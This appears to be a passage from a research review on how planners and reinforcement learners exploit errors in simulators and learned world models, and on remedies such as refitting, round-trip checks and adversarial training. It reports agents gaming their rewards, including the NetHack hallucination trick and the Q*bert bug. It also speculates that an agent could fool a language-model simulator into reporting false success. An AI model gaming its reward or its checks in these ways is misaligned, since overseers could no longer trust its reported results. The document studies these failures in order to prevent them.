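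In *Can Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control Generalize Across Physics Engines?*, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2020) made a broader comparison by training several model-free algorithms on standard control tasks in one engine and testing the policies in another. For each combination, they trained 100 policies with different random seeds and tested each 100 times. The table gives average scores for two balancing tasks in MuJoCo and PyBullet. The highest possible score for the single pendulum is 200.

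| Task and algorithm | Trained in | Score in the same engine | Score in the other engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum, TD3 | PyBullet | 182 | 2.4 |
| Single pendulum, TD3 | MuJoCo | 199 | 112 |
| Single pendulum, DDPG | PyBullet | 175 | 6 |
| Single pendulum, DDPG | MuJoCo | 17 | 105 |
| Double pendulum, PPO | PyBullet | 1,855 | 95 |
| Double pendulum, PPO | MuJoCo | 1,709 | 1,141 |

Policies trained in PyBullet almost always failed in MuJoCo, while policies trained in MuJoCo often kept much of their score in PyBullet. This may be because PyBullet's version of the task is easier, which is a simpler explanation than that the learners exploited flaws in PyBullet. If it is easier, policies trained on it could fail in MuJoCo without having exploited anything. The DDPG results fit this explanation. The DDPG policies trained in MuJoCo scored only 17 there, so they can't have gained much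 by exploiting it, and they did six times better in PyBullet.

The two versions of a task may also differ in more than their physics. In a task with a simulated four-legged "ant", most of the variables that PyBullet gives the policy are dummies, while MuJoCo supplies real values. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro think differences in implementation are the most likely cause of failed transfers. They found that success depended mainly on the task and the engines, not on the learning algorithm. That fits the view that the feedback source matters more than the optimizer, although they compared only model-free algorithms.

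Separating exploitation from ordinary mismatch would require testing the policies in both engines throughout training. A score that kept rising in the first engine while falling in the second would point to exploitation. A score that was low in the second engine from the start would suggest a mismatch. Even a policy that did well in both engines could be exploiting a simplification they share.

### Environments simulated by language models

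Some developers now train software agents against a language model that simulates the environment. When the agent calls a tool or clicks a button, the language model writes what a real program might have returned. The language model is a learned model, but it usually hasn't been fitted to recordings of the program it imitates.

*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of these methods, describes a recurring problem called *hallucination drift*. As an agent explores situations that the simulator wasn't trained on, the simulator's responses become less and less like those of any real environment. The Doom model has the same weakness. One remedy is to restrict what the simulator can produce, for example to valid web pages, which makes long simulated sessions more stable.

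*EnvSimBench* (2026) warns that agents will optimize against corrupted rewards if the simulated responses are wrong. The warning is plausible, but it is conditional, and drift alone doesn't show that an agent exploited the simulator. In the closest case in Dharna and colleagues' collection, a language model added misleading comments to its programming puzzles, but the second model was labelling the puzzles, not simulating an environment.

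Language-model simulators could be easier to exploit in one respect, because the agent's actions are often text that the simulator reads before it writes its response. An agent might learn to phrase a request as though it had already succeeded, and the simulator might then report success where a real program would return an error. If the same language model also calculates the reward, one mistake could make both the simulated outcome and the reward wrong.

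In one such system, Simia-RL, a language model both simulated the environment and calculated the reward. On a benchmark of office tasks, agents trained in the simulation still did better than agents trained in the real environment. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* suggests that the simulated responses were more consistent and easier to explore than the noisy real ones. With executable environments, researchers can check such results by running the same action in the real program and comparing its response with the simulated one.

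## How search effort and the choice of optimizer change exploitation

If an optimizer exploits only the errors that its search reaches, searching longer or differently should change the result even when the model stays the same. Tian and colleagues tested this by running two common planners on three released world models and executing the current plan after every round of search. On some tasks, further search turned many working plans into failing ones, and on others it did almost no damage.

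The plan that ended on the wrong side of the wall came from the Wall task. The study also includes a separate navigation task, TwoRoom. The three world models, DINO-WM, LeWM and JEPA-WM, predict the features that a vision network would extract from future images.

### How CEM and MPPI search

A plan on Wall consists of five blocks of five actions, and the model predicts one new state per block. The cross-entropy method (CEM) planner samples 300 plans per round and refits its distribution to the best 30. The distribution has a separate mean and spread for each action. After 30 rounds, CEM returns the mean plan rather than the best plan it sampled.

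Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) also samples plans around a mean, but it doesn't treat all the survivors equally. In its usual form, it averages the plans with weights proportional to

exp(−c/λ),

where c is a plan's predicted cost and λ is a temperature that the designer chooses.

Suppose three candidate plans have values of 4, 2 and 0 for an action and predicted costs of 1, 2 and 3. If CEM keeps the best two, the new mean is 3. With a temperature of λ = 1, MPPI gives the candidates weights of 67%, 24% and 9%, and the new mean is 3.15. With λ = 0.2, the best candidate gets 99% of the weight and the new mean is 3.99. At low temperatures, MPPI therefore almost copies the top-scoring plan, whose score is also the most likely to be too good.

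### More search, worse plans

When CEM planned with DINO-WM on Wall, its success rate peaked at 0.56 after 11 rounds, then fell to 0.39 after 30 rounds and 0.28 after 60, even as the predicted cost kept falling. Across Wall, TwoRoom and Cube (a task in which a robot arm moves a cube), the search lowered the predicted cost by a factor of 30 to 200. The true cost of the executed plan reached its minimum early and then rose.

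The decline was much smaller on the other two tasks. Success fell from 0.68 to 0.64 on Cube and from 0.80 to 0.77 on TwoRoom.

The number of rounds seems to matter more than the number of plans scored. With 900 candidates per round instead of 300, CEM scored 27,000 plans on each Wall problem and its success rate was 0.45. With 60 rounds of 300, it scored fewer plans, 18,000, but its success rate was lower, at 0.28. This may be because extra rounds can move the sampling distribution further from where it started, while extra candidates sample the same distribution more densely.

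Tian and colleagues also executed 50 candidates from a single round and compared their predicted and true costs. On Wall, 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs on average at round 10, but only 44% did at round 20. This fits the optimizer's curse, which is stronger when the remaining candidates are nearly equal.

A share of 44% doesn't fully explain why the plans got worse, because selecting on a noisy score doesn't necessarily reduce true value. If the share were the same in every problem, the candidate with the lower predicted cost would still have the lower true cost on average. The model must therefore have ranked bad plans above good ones in at least some problems, and an average over problems can hide this.

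### Thirteen combinations of model, task and planner

Tian and colleagues compare planners by their *adversarial rate*. Of the problems that a planner solves after at least one round, this is the share that it fails after the last round. The table gives the rate for all thirteen combinations they tested, with the counts in brackets.

| Model and task | CEM | MPPI |
|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | 52% (64 of 122) | 68% (75 of 111) |
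| LeWM, Reacher | 47% (64 of 137) | Not tested |
| LeWM, Cube | 16% (25 of 152) | 17% (25 of 151) |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | 14% (15 of 104) | 32% (35 of 110) |
| LeWM, PushT | 8% (15 of 178) | Not tested |
| LeWM, TwoRoom | 7% (12 of 165) | 7% (13 of 185) |
| JEPA-WM, PushT | 6% (3 of 48) | Not tested |
| DINO-WM, PushT | 0% (0 of 46) | Not tested |
| DINO-WM, PointMaze | 0% (0 of 50) | Not tested |

The adversarial rate probably overstates the damage. On Wall with DINO-WM, CEM solved 122 of 148 problems (82%) after at least one round, but no single round solved more than 56%. Some plans must have succeeded in some rounds and failed in others, and a plan that works by luck in one round out of 30 counts as solved and then lost. Between the best round and the last, the number of solved problems fell by only about 30% on Wall, 6% on Cube and 4% on TwoRoom. This comparison understates the damage, because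 problems solved late in the search offset problems lost.

By either measure, more search did considerable harm on Wall and little on TwoRoom. The zeros in the table are also evidence against the strongest form of the universal view, because CEM optimized against an imperfect model in those cases too and lost nothing.

### Comparing planners and comparing models

Four rows of the table compare MPPI with CEM on the same model and task. On Wall, MPPI lost a larger share than CEM with both models, 68% against 52% and 32% against 14%. The planners were nearly equal on Cube, at 17% against 16%, and on TwoRoom, at 7% each. In a rough calculation that treats the two planners' problems as independent samples, the Wall differences are about 2.4 and 3.1 standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. MPPI may have done worse because it gives the top-scoring plans more weight, but Tian and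 colleagues didn't test this.

Changing the model or the task affected the adversarial rate more than changing the planner did. CEM's rate ranged from 0% to 52% across models and tasks, while the largest gap between planners on the same model and task was 18 percentage points. On Wall, switching from DINO-WM to JEPA-WM lowered the rate from 52% to 14% for CEM and from 68% to 32% for MPPI. With DINO-WM, CEM's rate fell from 52% on Wall to 0% on PushT, a task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block.

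These figures suggest that the model and the task matter more than the choice between CEM and MPPI. This result may not extend to other optimizers, because CEM and MPPI are similar methods that both sample plans around a mean. The figures also cover nine pairings of model and task but only two planners, which gives the pairings more room to differ.

Repairing the model gave the fairest test of its influence. In the Wall recordings, the agent moves two units per unit of action in the images but only one in the stored positions. DINO-WM learned both rates, so it predicts only half the actual change in the agent's position, although its error on held-out data looked normal. The failing plans exploit this underestimate by using actions that are too large.

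Fine-tuning the model on corrected positions cut CEM's adversarial rate from 52% to 5% and raised its final success rate from 0.39 to 0.82. The extra training can't explain this, because on a set of 50 problems the same fine-tuning reached a success rate of only 0.42 with the original labels, compared with 0.84 with corrected labels. The planner, the task and the 30 rounds of search were unchanged, so nearly all the exploitation on Wall depended on one repairable error. This is strong evidence that the learning setup determines how much exploitation occurs, although the error had to be found before it could be repaired.

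### Why the model does not reveal its bad plans

A planner could reject adversarial plans if it could recognize them. Tian and colleagues tested several scores for this purpose, using problems that CEM had solved in an earlier round. They evaluated each score by the probability that it would rank a randomly chosen failing plan as more suspicious than a randomly chosen working one. This probability is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for random guessing.

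| Score | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance from the predicted outcome to the nearest training example | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best of several other tests for unfamiliar predictions | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Largest action in the plan | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Share of actions outside the range of the training data | 0.63 | 0.56 |

The scores based on predictions fail because the planner has already selected plans whose predicted outcome looks like the goal. On Wall, the predicted outcomes of all but one of the failing plans were as close to the training data as real images are, so looking for unfamiliar predictions does little to detect such plans.

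Limiting the actions didn't solve the problem either. When Tian and colleagues restricted every sampled action to the range of the training data, CEM's success rate rose from 0.39 to 0.52 on Wall but fell from 0.64 to 0.61 on Cube and from 0.77 to 0.70 on TwoRoom. Only 3% of the actions on Cube had been out of range, and the adversarial rate there stayed at 16%. The failing plans on Cube combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted.

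### Reading the actions back from the prediction

Tian and colleagues check whether a plan's actions match its predicted states. They train a small network to infer the actions between two consecutive states. The planner applies this network to the model's predictions and penalizes any mismatch between the inferred and planned actions. They call this the *round-trip check* because it goes from actions to predicted states and back.

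The network infers only the sum of each block of five actions, because many different blocks lead to the same next state. An agent that moves right in the first two steps and then rests ends up in the same place as one that rests first and moves right in the last two. The states before and after the block therefore show the total movement but not the order of the actions. On TwoRoom, a network trained to infer individual actions did no better than guessing their average.

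If r is the average squared mismatch over the blocks, the planner minimizes

ĉ + β · (σ(ĉ)/σ(r)) · r,

where ĉ is the predicted cost, σ is the standard deviation over the candidates in the round, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The ratio puts the two terms on the same scale.

Suppose that a failing plan has a predicted cost of 1 and a mismatch of 16, while a working plan has a predicted cost of 3 and a mismatch of 1. The planner multiplies the mismatch by a fixed factor, adds it to the predicted cost, and picks the plan with the lower total. If the factor is 0.2, the totals are 4.2 and 3.2, and the planner picks the working plan. If the factor is 0.1, the totals are 2.6 and 3.1, and it picks the failing plan. The check works if it penalizes bad plans enough to outweigh their misleadingly low predicted costs, even if it doesn't identify them reliably.

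With the check, CEM's final success rate rose from 0.39 to 0.76 on Wall with DINO-WM and from 0.64 to 0.79 on Cube. For MPPI on Wall, it rose from 0.24 to 0.55 with DINO-WM and from 0.56 to 0.94 with JEPA-WM. All seven combinations with adversarial rates of 14% or more improved, five of them significantly. The check increases planning time by only 0.2% to 3.1%.

Other remedies helped less on Wall. Stopping CEM at its best round gave a success rate of 0.56, and penalizing plans on which five models disagreed gave 0.61. Replanning was more effective. CEM alone reached 0.88 with its second plan under the standard Wall protocol, which stops each search after 10 rounds and lets the agent plan again. Adding the check raised this only to 0.89.

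The penalty did not significantly improve any of the six combinations with low adversarial rates, and five got worse. CEM's success rate on PushT with JEPA-WM fell from 0.67 to 0.52. A penalty that steers the planner away from errors can also steer it away from good plans, so Tian and colleagues recommend testing a planner first and not adding the penalty if the planner rarely loses solved problems.

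Even with the check in place, doubling the number of search rounds on Wall lowered the success rate from 0.76 to 0.65. That is still far better than the 0.28 with CEM alone, but the drop suggests that the check slows exploitation without ending it.

### Planners that follow the gradient

CEM and MPPI need only the model's predictions. If the model is a neural network, a planner can also calculate the gradient of the predicted return with respect to the actions, and repeatedly adjust all the actions in the direction that increases the predicted return. People create adversarial images for image classifiers in much the same way, by adjusting pixels instead of actions.

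Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019) made this comparison years earlier in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*. They described planning as an adversarial attack on the agent's own model and argued that a more efficient optimizer is more likely to exploit the model's errors. In one example, they trained a model of a chemical reactor on data from ordinary controllers and used gradients to plan an increase in production. The plan changed the valves abruptly, and when they executed it in the reactor simulation, the pressure exceeded its safety limit.

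They also compared optimizers on the same models of Half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. They trained three models for 300 episodes each, then ran several planners on each model for five episodes. Adam is a gradient method normally used to train neural networks.

| Planner | Average return |
|---|---|
| CEM | 10,955 ± 2,865 |
| CEM with a penalty for unfamiliar plans | 12,967 ± 3,216 |
| Adam | Failed completely |
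| Adam with the same penalty | 12,796 ± 2,716 |

The penalty comes from a *denoising autoencoder*, a network trained to remove noise from short stretches of recorded states and actions. It barely changes familiar stretches but changes unfamiliar ones a lot, so the size of the change measures how unfamiliar a plan is. The planner subtracts the square of this change from the predicted return.

With the models held fixed, the choice of optimizer in this experiment determined whether the result was a good runner or a total failure. This effect is much larger than any difference between CEM and MPPI. With the penalty, however, the two optimizers did about equally well. The optimizer seems to matter mainly because it determines how far the search strays from what the model has learned.

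The test put Adam at a disadvantage because CEM had chosen the actions while the models were being trained, so the training data covered the regions that CEM's plans tend to reach. Adam might have performed better with a model trained on data from its own plans.

Exploitation also depended on the task. Neither optimizer exploited the model on Cartpole, where the only action is to push a cart left or right. The model was already good after a few episodes, and the search stayed close to the model's training data. Tasks with more joints to control have more combinations of actions that the data don't cover.

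A gradient planner can also exploit a model through its state inputs. In *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models*, Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues (2026) built a planner that adjusts a plan's intermediate states as well as its actions, and penalizes steps that don't match the model's predictions. This lets it evaluate all the steps in parallel. But they found that a tiny change to a state far from the goal could make the model predict that doing nothing would reach the goal in one step.

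Gradients with respect to actions behaved better, so their planner uses those and ignores the gradients that pass through the state inputs. They prove that an objective that ignores the state gradients can't guarantee that its best solutions obey the model's dynamics. The planner therefore periodically runs the whole plan through the model and takes an ordinary gradient step on the actions. On long tasks, its success rate was up to 10% higher than that of existing planners, in less than half the computing time. How much an optimizer can exploit a model thus depends partly on which of the model's inputs it can change.

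### A planner with little sign of exploitation

In *Dream-MPC*, Spieler and Behnke (2026) report a gradient planner that shows little sign of exploiting its model. It starts with five action sequences proposed by a learned policy, improves each with a single gradient step, executes the first action of the best sequence, and plans again. In a version built on Dreamer, a system that learns a policy inside a world model, this takes 75 model evaluations per decision, compared with 120,000 for a standard CEM planner on the same tasks.

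Spieler and Behnke compared predicted and actual returns on Acrobot Swingup, in which one motor has to swing up a two-part pendulum. Over three training runs with ten test episodes each, the differences were quite small. They conclude that the policy may not be exploiting the model. They suggest that the planner doesn't look far enough ahead for errors to build up, and that replanning at every step corrects some of the errors.

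Both explanations are plausible but need qualification. Spieler and Behnke elsewhere call Dreamer's planning horizon relatively long. Boney and colleagues point out that replanning can also make exploitation worse, because a planner that starts from its previous solution in effect continues the same search. *Dream-MPC* limits this by taking one gradient step per decision and keeping only a tenth of the previous solution.

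The small amount of search may be a better explanation. Acrobot, like Cartpole, also has only one action to control, so there may have been little to exploit. A heavier search on the same model would help separate these explanations, but the comparison of returns doesn't include one. In other experiments, Spieler and Behnke found that more gradient steps or a longer horizon lowered performance in some environments, and they suspect model error was the reason.

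### A bug that appeared after longer training

Model-free optimizers search over policies instead of plans. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) compared two evolution strategies on eight Atari games with the same scoring, network and computing time. In every round, both methods make 798 slightly altered copies of a neural network and let each copy play. The older, "canonical" method averages the best 50 copies, giving more weight to the better ones, much as CEM averages its best plans. OpenAI's method estimates a gradient from the ranking of all the copies.

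One of the games was Q*bert, in which the player hops around a pyramid of cubes. After the shorter of two training budgets, all six runs averaged between 1,250 and 8,275 points. After about five times as much training, the three OpenAI runs scored between 4,300 and 12,775, while the canonical runs scored 5,137, 16,673 and 263,242.

The highest score came from a bug that kept the game from moving on to the second level after the first, while the agent kept collecting points by hopping between platforms. The same network scored low in 22 of 30 test games, and the other eight must have averaged close to a million points.

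Since the game didn't change, this is fairly direct evidence that longer search can find exploits that shorter search misses. It is much weaker evidence about the choice of optimizer, because only one of the three canonical runs scored so highly. If every run of either method had a one-in-three chance of finding the bug, all three OpenAI runs would miss it about 30% of the time.

### The player that hallucinated the Oracle

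The environment also stayed the same in a study of NetHack, a text-based dungeon game. Dharna and colleagues recount that Klissarov and colleagues trained a learner to find a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down. Earlier methods had often failed at this task. Klissarov and colleagues added a reward based on a language model's judgements of what progress in the game looks like, and their learner succeeded in 40% of attempts.

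The learner passed the success check without leaving the first level. It hunted for a monster called a yellow mold, killed it and ate it, which makes the player hallucinate. Every monster on the screen then keeps changing its appearance at random. Often a monster next to the player eventually looked like the Oracle, and the success check accepted it.

The flaw had always been in the environment, but earlier algorithms tested there hadn't found it. Klissarov and colleagues suspect that the added reward made the learner explore more deeply and encounter rarer parts of the game. The result fits the idea that stronger search finds more exploits, but it isn't a controlled comparison of optimizers, because the new learner also received a different reward. Whatever the cause, a simulator in which weaker learners found no exploits may still contain some that a stronger learner will find.

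### Walking without feet

Different optimizers sometimes find similar tricks. Batra and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to walk with PPGA, an algorithm that combines reinforcement learning with a search for varied behaviour. An attempt at a walking task usually ends when the robot's torso drops too low, but they removed this rule. The humanoid fell over at once and learned to push itself along with its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air and hardly touching the ground with its feet. An evolutionary algorithm called MAP-Elites had earlier found a similar solution for a six-legged robot, which flipped onto its back and moved quickly without using its feet.

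Dharna and colleagues take the resemblance as evidence that reinforcement learning and evolution routinely discover similar exploits. But the robots differed as well as the algorithms, so the comparison doesn't hold the environment fixed. The algorithms also share an objective, which is to find a good solution for each of many kinds of behaviour. Both Batra and colleagues and the researchers with the six-legged robot defined those kinds by how much of the time each foot touches the ground. Searching for gaits with every amount of foot contact includes searching for one with none, so the shared objective explains the resemblance at least as well as any general tendency of optimizers to exploit flaws.

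## Whether experience in the target environment corrects the exploit

Repairing the Wall model removed nearly all the exploitation there, but Tian and colleagues first had to find out that the position labels were wrong. An optimizer that learns from its own failures might not need anyone to diagnose the fault. Suppose that a policy exploits an error in a learned model. The correction loop then runs as follows:

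1. Someone executes the policy in the target environment, where it fails.
2. The recording of the failure joins the model's training data.
3. Refitting on these data teaches the model to predict the failure.
4. The optimizer searches the refitted model, where the exploit no longer scores well.

On the hill, one recorded fall could be enough.

Experience in the target environment can correct an exploit only if people can tolerate the failure that exposes it. A dropped banana delays a robot's owners by a few seconds, but a car that learned about pedestrians this way could kill someone.

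The recording also has to contain the failure. A faulty sensor, or wrong labels like those on Wall, would only confirm the mistake.

Finally, refitting must remove errors faster than it adds them. Suppose a model has 20 exploitable errors and each round removes one. If refitting adds a new error every other round, the loop needs about 40 rounds to remove them all. If it adds one every round, the loop never finishes. In practice the loop can stop earlier, because an error does harm only if it makes a bad policy outscore the good ones.

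The loop also corrects only overestimates, because an optimizer visits the places that the model overrates and so tests those predictions. If the model wrongly puts a pit at position 3, the walker never goes there, so the loop never corrects the error. A policy can therefore stop exploiting its model and still be mediocre, which is why many learners also try some actions that look bad.

### Short rollouts from real states

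Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) described an influential version of the loop in *When to Trust Your Model*. Their learner keeps gathering experience in the target environment and refitting a group of models to that experience. It also runs its current policy in a model for a few steps at a time, starting from states it has visited in the target environment. A model-free algorithm then trains the policy on these short runs.

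Starting from real states limits how far an error can grow. If a model makes a serious mistake in 1% of its steps, about 95% of five-step branches contain no serious mistakes, compared with fewer than 1% of 500-step episodes.

On a simulated four-legged "ant", the method did as well after 300,000 steps in the environment as the model-free learner alone did after 3 million. On a simulated one-legged hopper, returns in the model closely followed returns in the environment. Janner and colleagues suggested that a policy may not exploit its model at all if the branches are short enough, although short branches have side effects.

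The target environment was itself a simulation, a physics engine in which a fall does no damage. The learner also refitted its models throughout, so the result doesn't separate the benefit of short branches from that of fresh data.

### A humanoid that made a box teleport

Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, ran the loop on a physical humanoid robot that had to grasp a box by its flexible handle and lift it off a table. They trained the policy entirely inside a model that generates camera images. They first fitted this model to 16.5 hours of unstructured play on the real robot.

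The optimizer found ways to lift the box without grasping it. In one imagined episode, the policy moved the hand into a lifting pose and the box teleported into its grasp. In another, the hand pulled the box closer while staying well away from it. The model probably filled in the missing box because a hand in a lifting pose usually held one in the recordings.

Amigo and colleagues then ran the exploiting policies on the real robot and fine-tuned the model on the recordings, which showed how the box actually moved. They did this seven times, adding between 0.19 and 1 hour of data each time. The total was 4.4 hours, about a fifth of the final dataset.

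Each round of fine-tuning started from the model trained only on play data, and used that data plus everything collected since. This probably reduced the risk of new errors, because mistakes introduced in one round didn't carry over into the next model, and each new model was still trained on the old data.

The final policy grasped and lifted the real box in 8 of 10 attempts without any practice on the robot. This result measures the whole system, and the evidence for the patches themselves is weaker. Amigo and colleagues compare imagined episodes before and after patching, and the patched model no longer produces the teleporting box or the invisible force. This shows that the loop removed two exploits from the model's predictions, but not how many of the eight successes depended on the loop. Another 4.4 hours of ordinary play might also have helped.

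The procedure also relied partly on people, who wore virtual-reality headsets, controlled the robot inside the model, and looked for places where the model's predictions were poor. They then collected more data there. A person can find errors in situations the current policy is unlikely to reach, including the pessimistic errors that the loop misses.

A policy that PPO trained in the same model succeeded in only 1 of 10 real attempts. PPO also earned less reward inside the model, so the policy may have failed because PPO learned the task badly, rather than because the patches protected against another optimizer's exploits but not PPO's.

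PPO had a different problem on another task, in which a four-legged robot had to push a cube into a soccer goal. It learned to approach the cube and back away repeatedly, collecting a small reward each time. The model may have predicted all of these movements correctly, in which case recordings of them would have corrected nothing. Amigo and colleagues stopped this behaviour by doubling the episode length.

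### A controlled test with robot policies in a video model

Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR*, provide a better test of whether the policy's own failures are more useful than extra data of any kind. They trained vision-language-action policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The training took place in a model that generates video of what each movement would do. The target environment was LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm.

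The table gives average success on two groups of ten LIBERO tasks. The starting policy had learned by imitation from one demonstration per task.

| Recordings used to train the video model | Success in LIBERO |
|---|---|
| None (the starting policy, with no practice in the model) | 50.0% |
| 1,500 of the starting policy | 75.8% |
| 2,500 of the starting policy | 77.5% |
| 1,500 of the starting policy and 1,000 of the partly trained policy | 82.5% |

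Another 1,000 recordings of the starting policy added 1.7 percentage points, while 1,000 recordings of the partly trained policy added 6.7. Since the number of recordings was the same, the 5-point gap probably reflects which policy produced them. This is good evidence for the loop, although the figures have no error margins.

The training curves fit the same explanation. Before the refit, success in the video model could keep rising while success in LIBERO lagged behind. After the refit, the two were more consistent. A policy exploiting the model would produce such a gap, although a lag is weaker evidence than a fall in LIBERO success would be.

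In the same table, 25.8 of the 32.5 points gained came from practice in a model that Jiang and colleagues never refitted, which suggests that a frozen model can still produce good results. The policy may have exploited some of the model's errors, but much more of what it learned was accurate.

Some imagined attempts also started at a recorded moment shortly before the policy usually failed. This gives the model fewer steps in which to make errors before the important part, as in the method of Janner and colleagues. Without these starts, average success on the two groups fell from 82.5% to 79.7%.

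Learning directly in the target environment avoids the model's errors, but it did much worse than learning with a video model given the same number of real attempts. Across four groups of tasks, the starting policy succeeded 40.5% of the time. Reinforcement learning on 2,500 real LIBERO attempts per group, too few to learn much from directly, raised this to 44.6%, while using 2,500 attempts to train and refit a video model raised it to 69.5%.

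Jiang and colleagues also tested policies on physical arms, with 30 trials per task. Average success rose from 51.1% to 80.0% on one arm and from 15.5% to 28.9% on a less precise one. These gains aren't evidence for the correction loop, because the team skipped the refitting step in the physical experiments to save effort. Instead, they recorded several saved versions of the starting policy to give the model a wider range of behaviour to learn from. The evidence for the loop comes from a simulator, where running another 1,000 attempts takes little effort.

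### Discounting doubtful successes

If refitting is too expensive, a designer can leave the model's errors in place and try to make the policy rely on them less. In *HaWMPO*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a separate network to judge the video model. It looks at eight generated frames, together with the robot's actions, and gives them an unreliability score H between 0 and 1. The reward R then becomes

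(1 − αH) · R,

where α sets the strength of the discount.

With α = 0.3, their usual setting, an imagined success with the worst possible score still keeps 70% of its reward, while a realistic failure gets none. The discount can therefore make a policy favor a realistic success over a doubtful one, but it can't rank a false success below a realistic failure. Because the training algorithm compares attempts at the same task, it will still reinforce the false success if most of the other attempts fail.

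On three groups of LIBERO tasks, average success rose from 48.7% to 63.7%. Chen and colleagues also ran the method from *WoVR* without its refitting step, and it reached 60.9%. The discount raised success by 8.0 and 2.6 points on two of the groups. On the third, it lowered success from 64.0% to 61.6%, but a stronger discount of α = 1 raised it to 66.2%.

On a physical humanoid, the policy succeeded in 32 of 40 attempts, compared with 27 for the starting policy and 29 for Chen and colleagues' version of *WoVR*. They call this real-world success preliminary. By a rough calculation, the gain over the starting policy is about 1.3 standard errors, so it could easily be luck.

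In a test on 50 short clips that people had labelled, the judging network rated a hallucinated clip as less reliable than an accurate one about 94% of the time. The scores that Tian and colleagues tried on Wall did about as well as guessing.

But Tian and colleagues tested plans that a search had already selected for looking successful, while these clips came from trajectories with a real recording to compare against. The judging network is also a frozen model, so a policy that trains against it could learn to exploit it by producing the hallucinations it misses.

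### When the planner's own failures don't help

In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) report a less encouraging result for the loop. They used a gradient planner with DINO-WM, one of the models that Tian and colleagues tested. On a maze task, the planner steadily reduced the distance to the goal in the model but did not reduce it at all in the simulator.

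One study tried to correct the exploit by executing the planner's plan in the simulator, recording where it really led, and fine-tuning the model on the result. This is the same idea as labelling the situations that an imitation learner gets itself into.

Their other method, adversarial training, needs no new experience. It takes a recorded step from state z to state z′ under action a. It then looks for small changes to z and a that make the model's prediction as wrong as possible, and trains the model to predict z′ anyway. In symbols, it adjusts the model f to minimize the average of

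max ‖f(z + δ₁, a + δ₂) − z′‖²,

where the maximum is over small changes δ₁ and δ₂.

The table gives success in simulation on 50 problems per task. The last column is CEM, the sampling planner from the previous section.

| Task | Gradient planner, original model | After training on the planner's failures | After adversarial training | CEM, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
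| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| PointMaze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |

Recording the planner's failures made no difference on two of the three tasks. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that missing data isn't necessarily the cause of the failures. They think the larger problem is that a tiny change in an action can change the model's prediction a lot. These large changes lead a gradient planner to plans that look good only in the model. Adversarial training trains the model to give similar predictions for similar actions, so there are fewer such plans to find.

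This is plausible, but the comparison wasn't equal. Adversarial training used 20,000 recordings on PushT and 2,000 on PointMaze, while the other method used 6,000 and 500 new ones. On Wall, both methods used the same number of recordings, but adversarial training went through them twice. With only 50 problems per task, the test could also have missed an improvement of several points.

A data error may explain the Wall result. If the simulator stored the agent's position in the same faulty way as the original recordings, fine-tuning would have trained the model on the same error again. On PointMaze, fine-tuning on the planner's failures raised success by 20 points but didn't close the gap between predicted and actual distance to the goal.

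Agrawal and colleagues also tested adversarial training on recordings of people moving around. On longer plans, the training brought the final body pose closer to the recorded one. No robot carried out the plans, so this result is evidence only about errors in predicted poses.

### Repair without running the policy

Some failures are too dangerous to cause deliberately in order to collect data. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) mentions a robotaxi that failed to model a pedestrian trapped underneath it and kept driving. The paper proposes having people inspect the model's predictions and correct the model, since anyone can recognize a physically impossible prediction, such as a box teleporting.

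The model produces two imagined events, and a person picks the more realistic one. Someone judging realism will reject a maze route that cuts through a wall. If they were asked which route is better, they might prefer that one because it is shorter, which would reward the exploit.

Training then makes the preferred event more probable under the model. If the model gives probabilities p and q to two single steps, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is p/(p + q). Suppose the model gives 30% to bumping into a wall and 60% to passing through it. The predicted chance that a person prefers the bump is then one third. If people choose the bump nearly every time, training shifts probability from passing through the wall to bumping into it.

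To use fewer labels, *RENEW* collects them mostly for situations where several copies of the model make different predictions. On 10-by-10 mazes, 1,600 labels raised the share of correct predictions from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when situations were chosen at random.

Random questions also made the model less accurate on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. After 100,000 labels, its prediction error had risen from 0.0377 to 0.0428, while targeted questions lowered it to 0.0257. Bhamidipaty and colleagues suggest that the random questions overwrote correct predictions.

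All these figures measure prediction error, and no policy was optimized against the repaired mazes to test whether it would still exploit errors in them. A 10 by 10 maze has at most 400 combinations of square and move, so an accuracy of 97.2% could leave about 11 predicted wrongly, and a planner needs only one wrong prediction that lets it pass through a wall.

So far, the preference labels have also come from a program that knew the true dynamics rather than from people, so the experiments don't test how reliably a person would spot the errors. Preferences also carry little information, so training a model from scratch took about a million labels to match 1,000 recorded steps. Checking where copies of a model disagree won't reveal an error they all share, such as one learned from the same bad position labels.

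### Correcting a simulator that people wrote

More training in a flawed simulator does not correct the exploit, as the collapsed bridge example showed, so someone has to fix the simulator, as the hide-and-seek researchers did.

Returns measured on the real machine can instead partly correct the exploit. *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization* (Muratore, Eilers and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that picks a range of simulator settings, such as masses and friction, and trains a policy across that range. The method then runs the policy on the real machine, records the return, and uses a statistical model of the returns so far to choose the next range. The resulting policies worked on physical machines in two tasks, swinging up a pendulum and catching a ball in a cup.

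The procedure favors simulator settings that produce a good policy, even if those settings are inaccurate. Extra friction in the simulator might produce a policy that copes with a worn gear on the real machine that the simulator leaves out, but no friction setting can add a cliff that is missing from the simulator.

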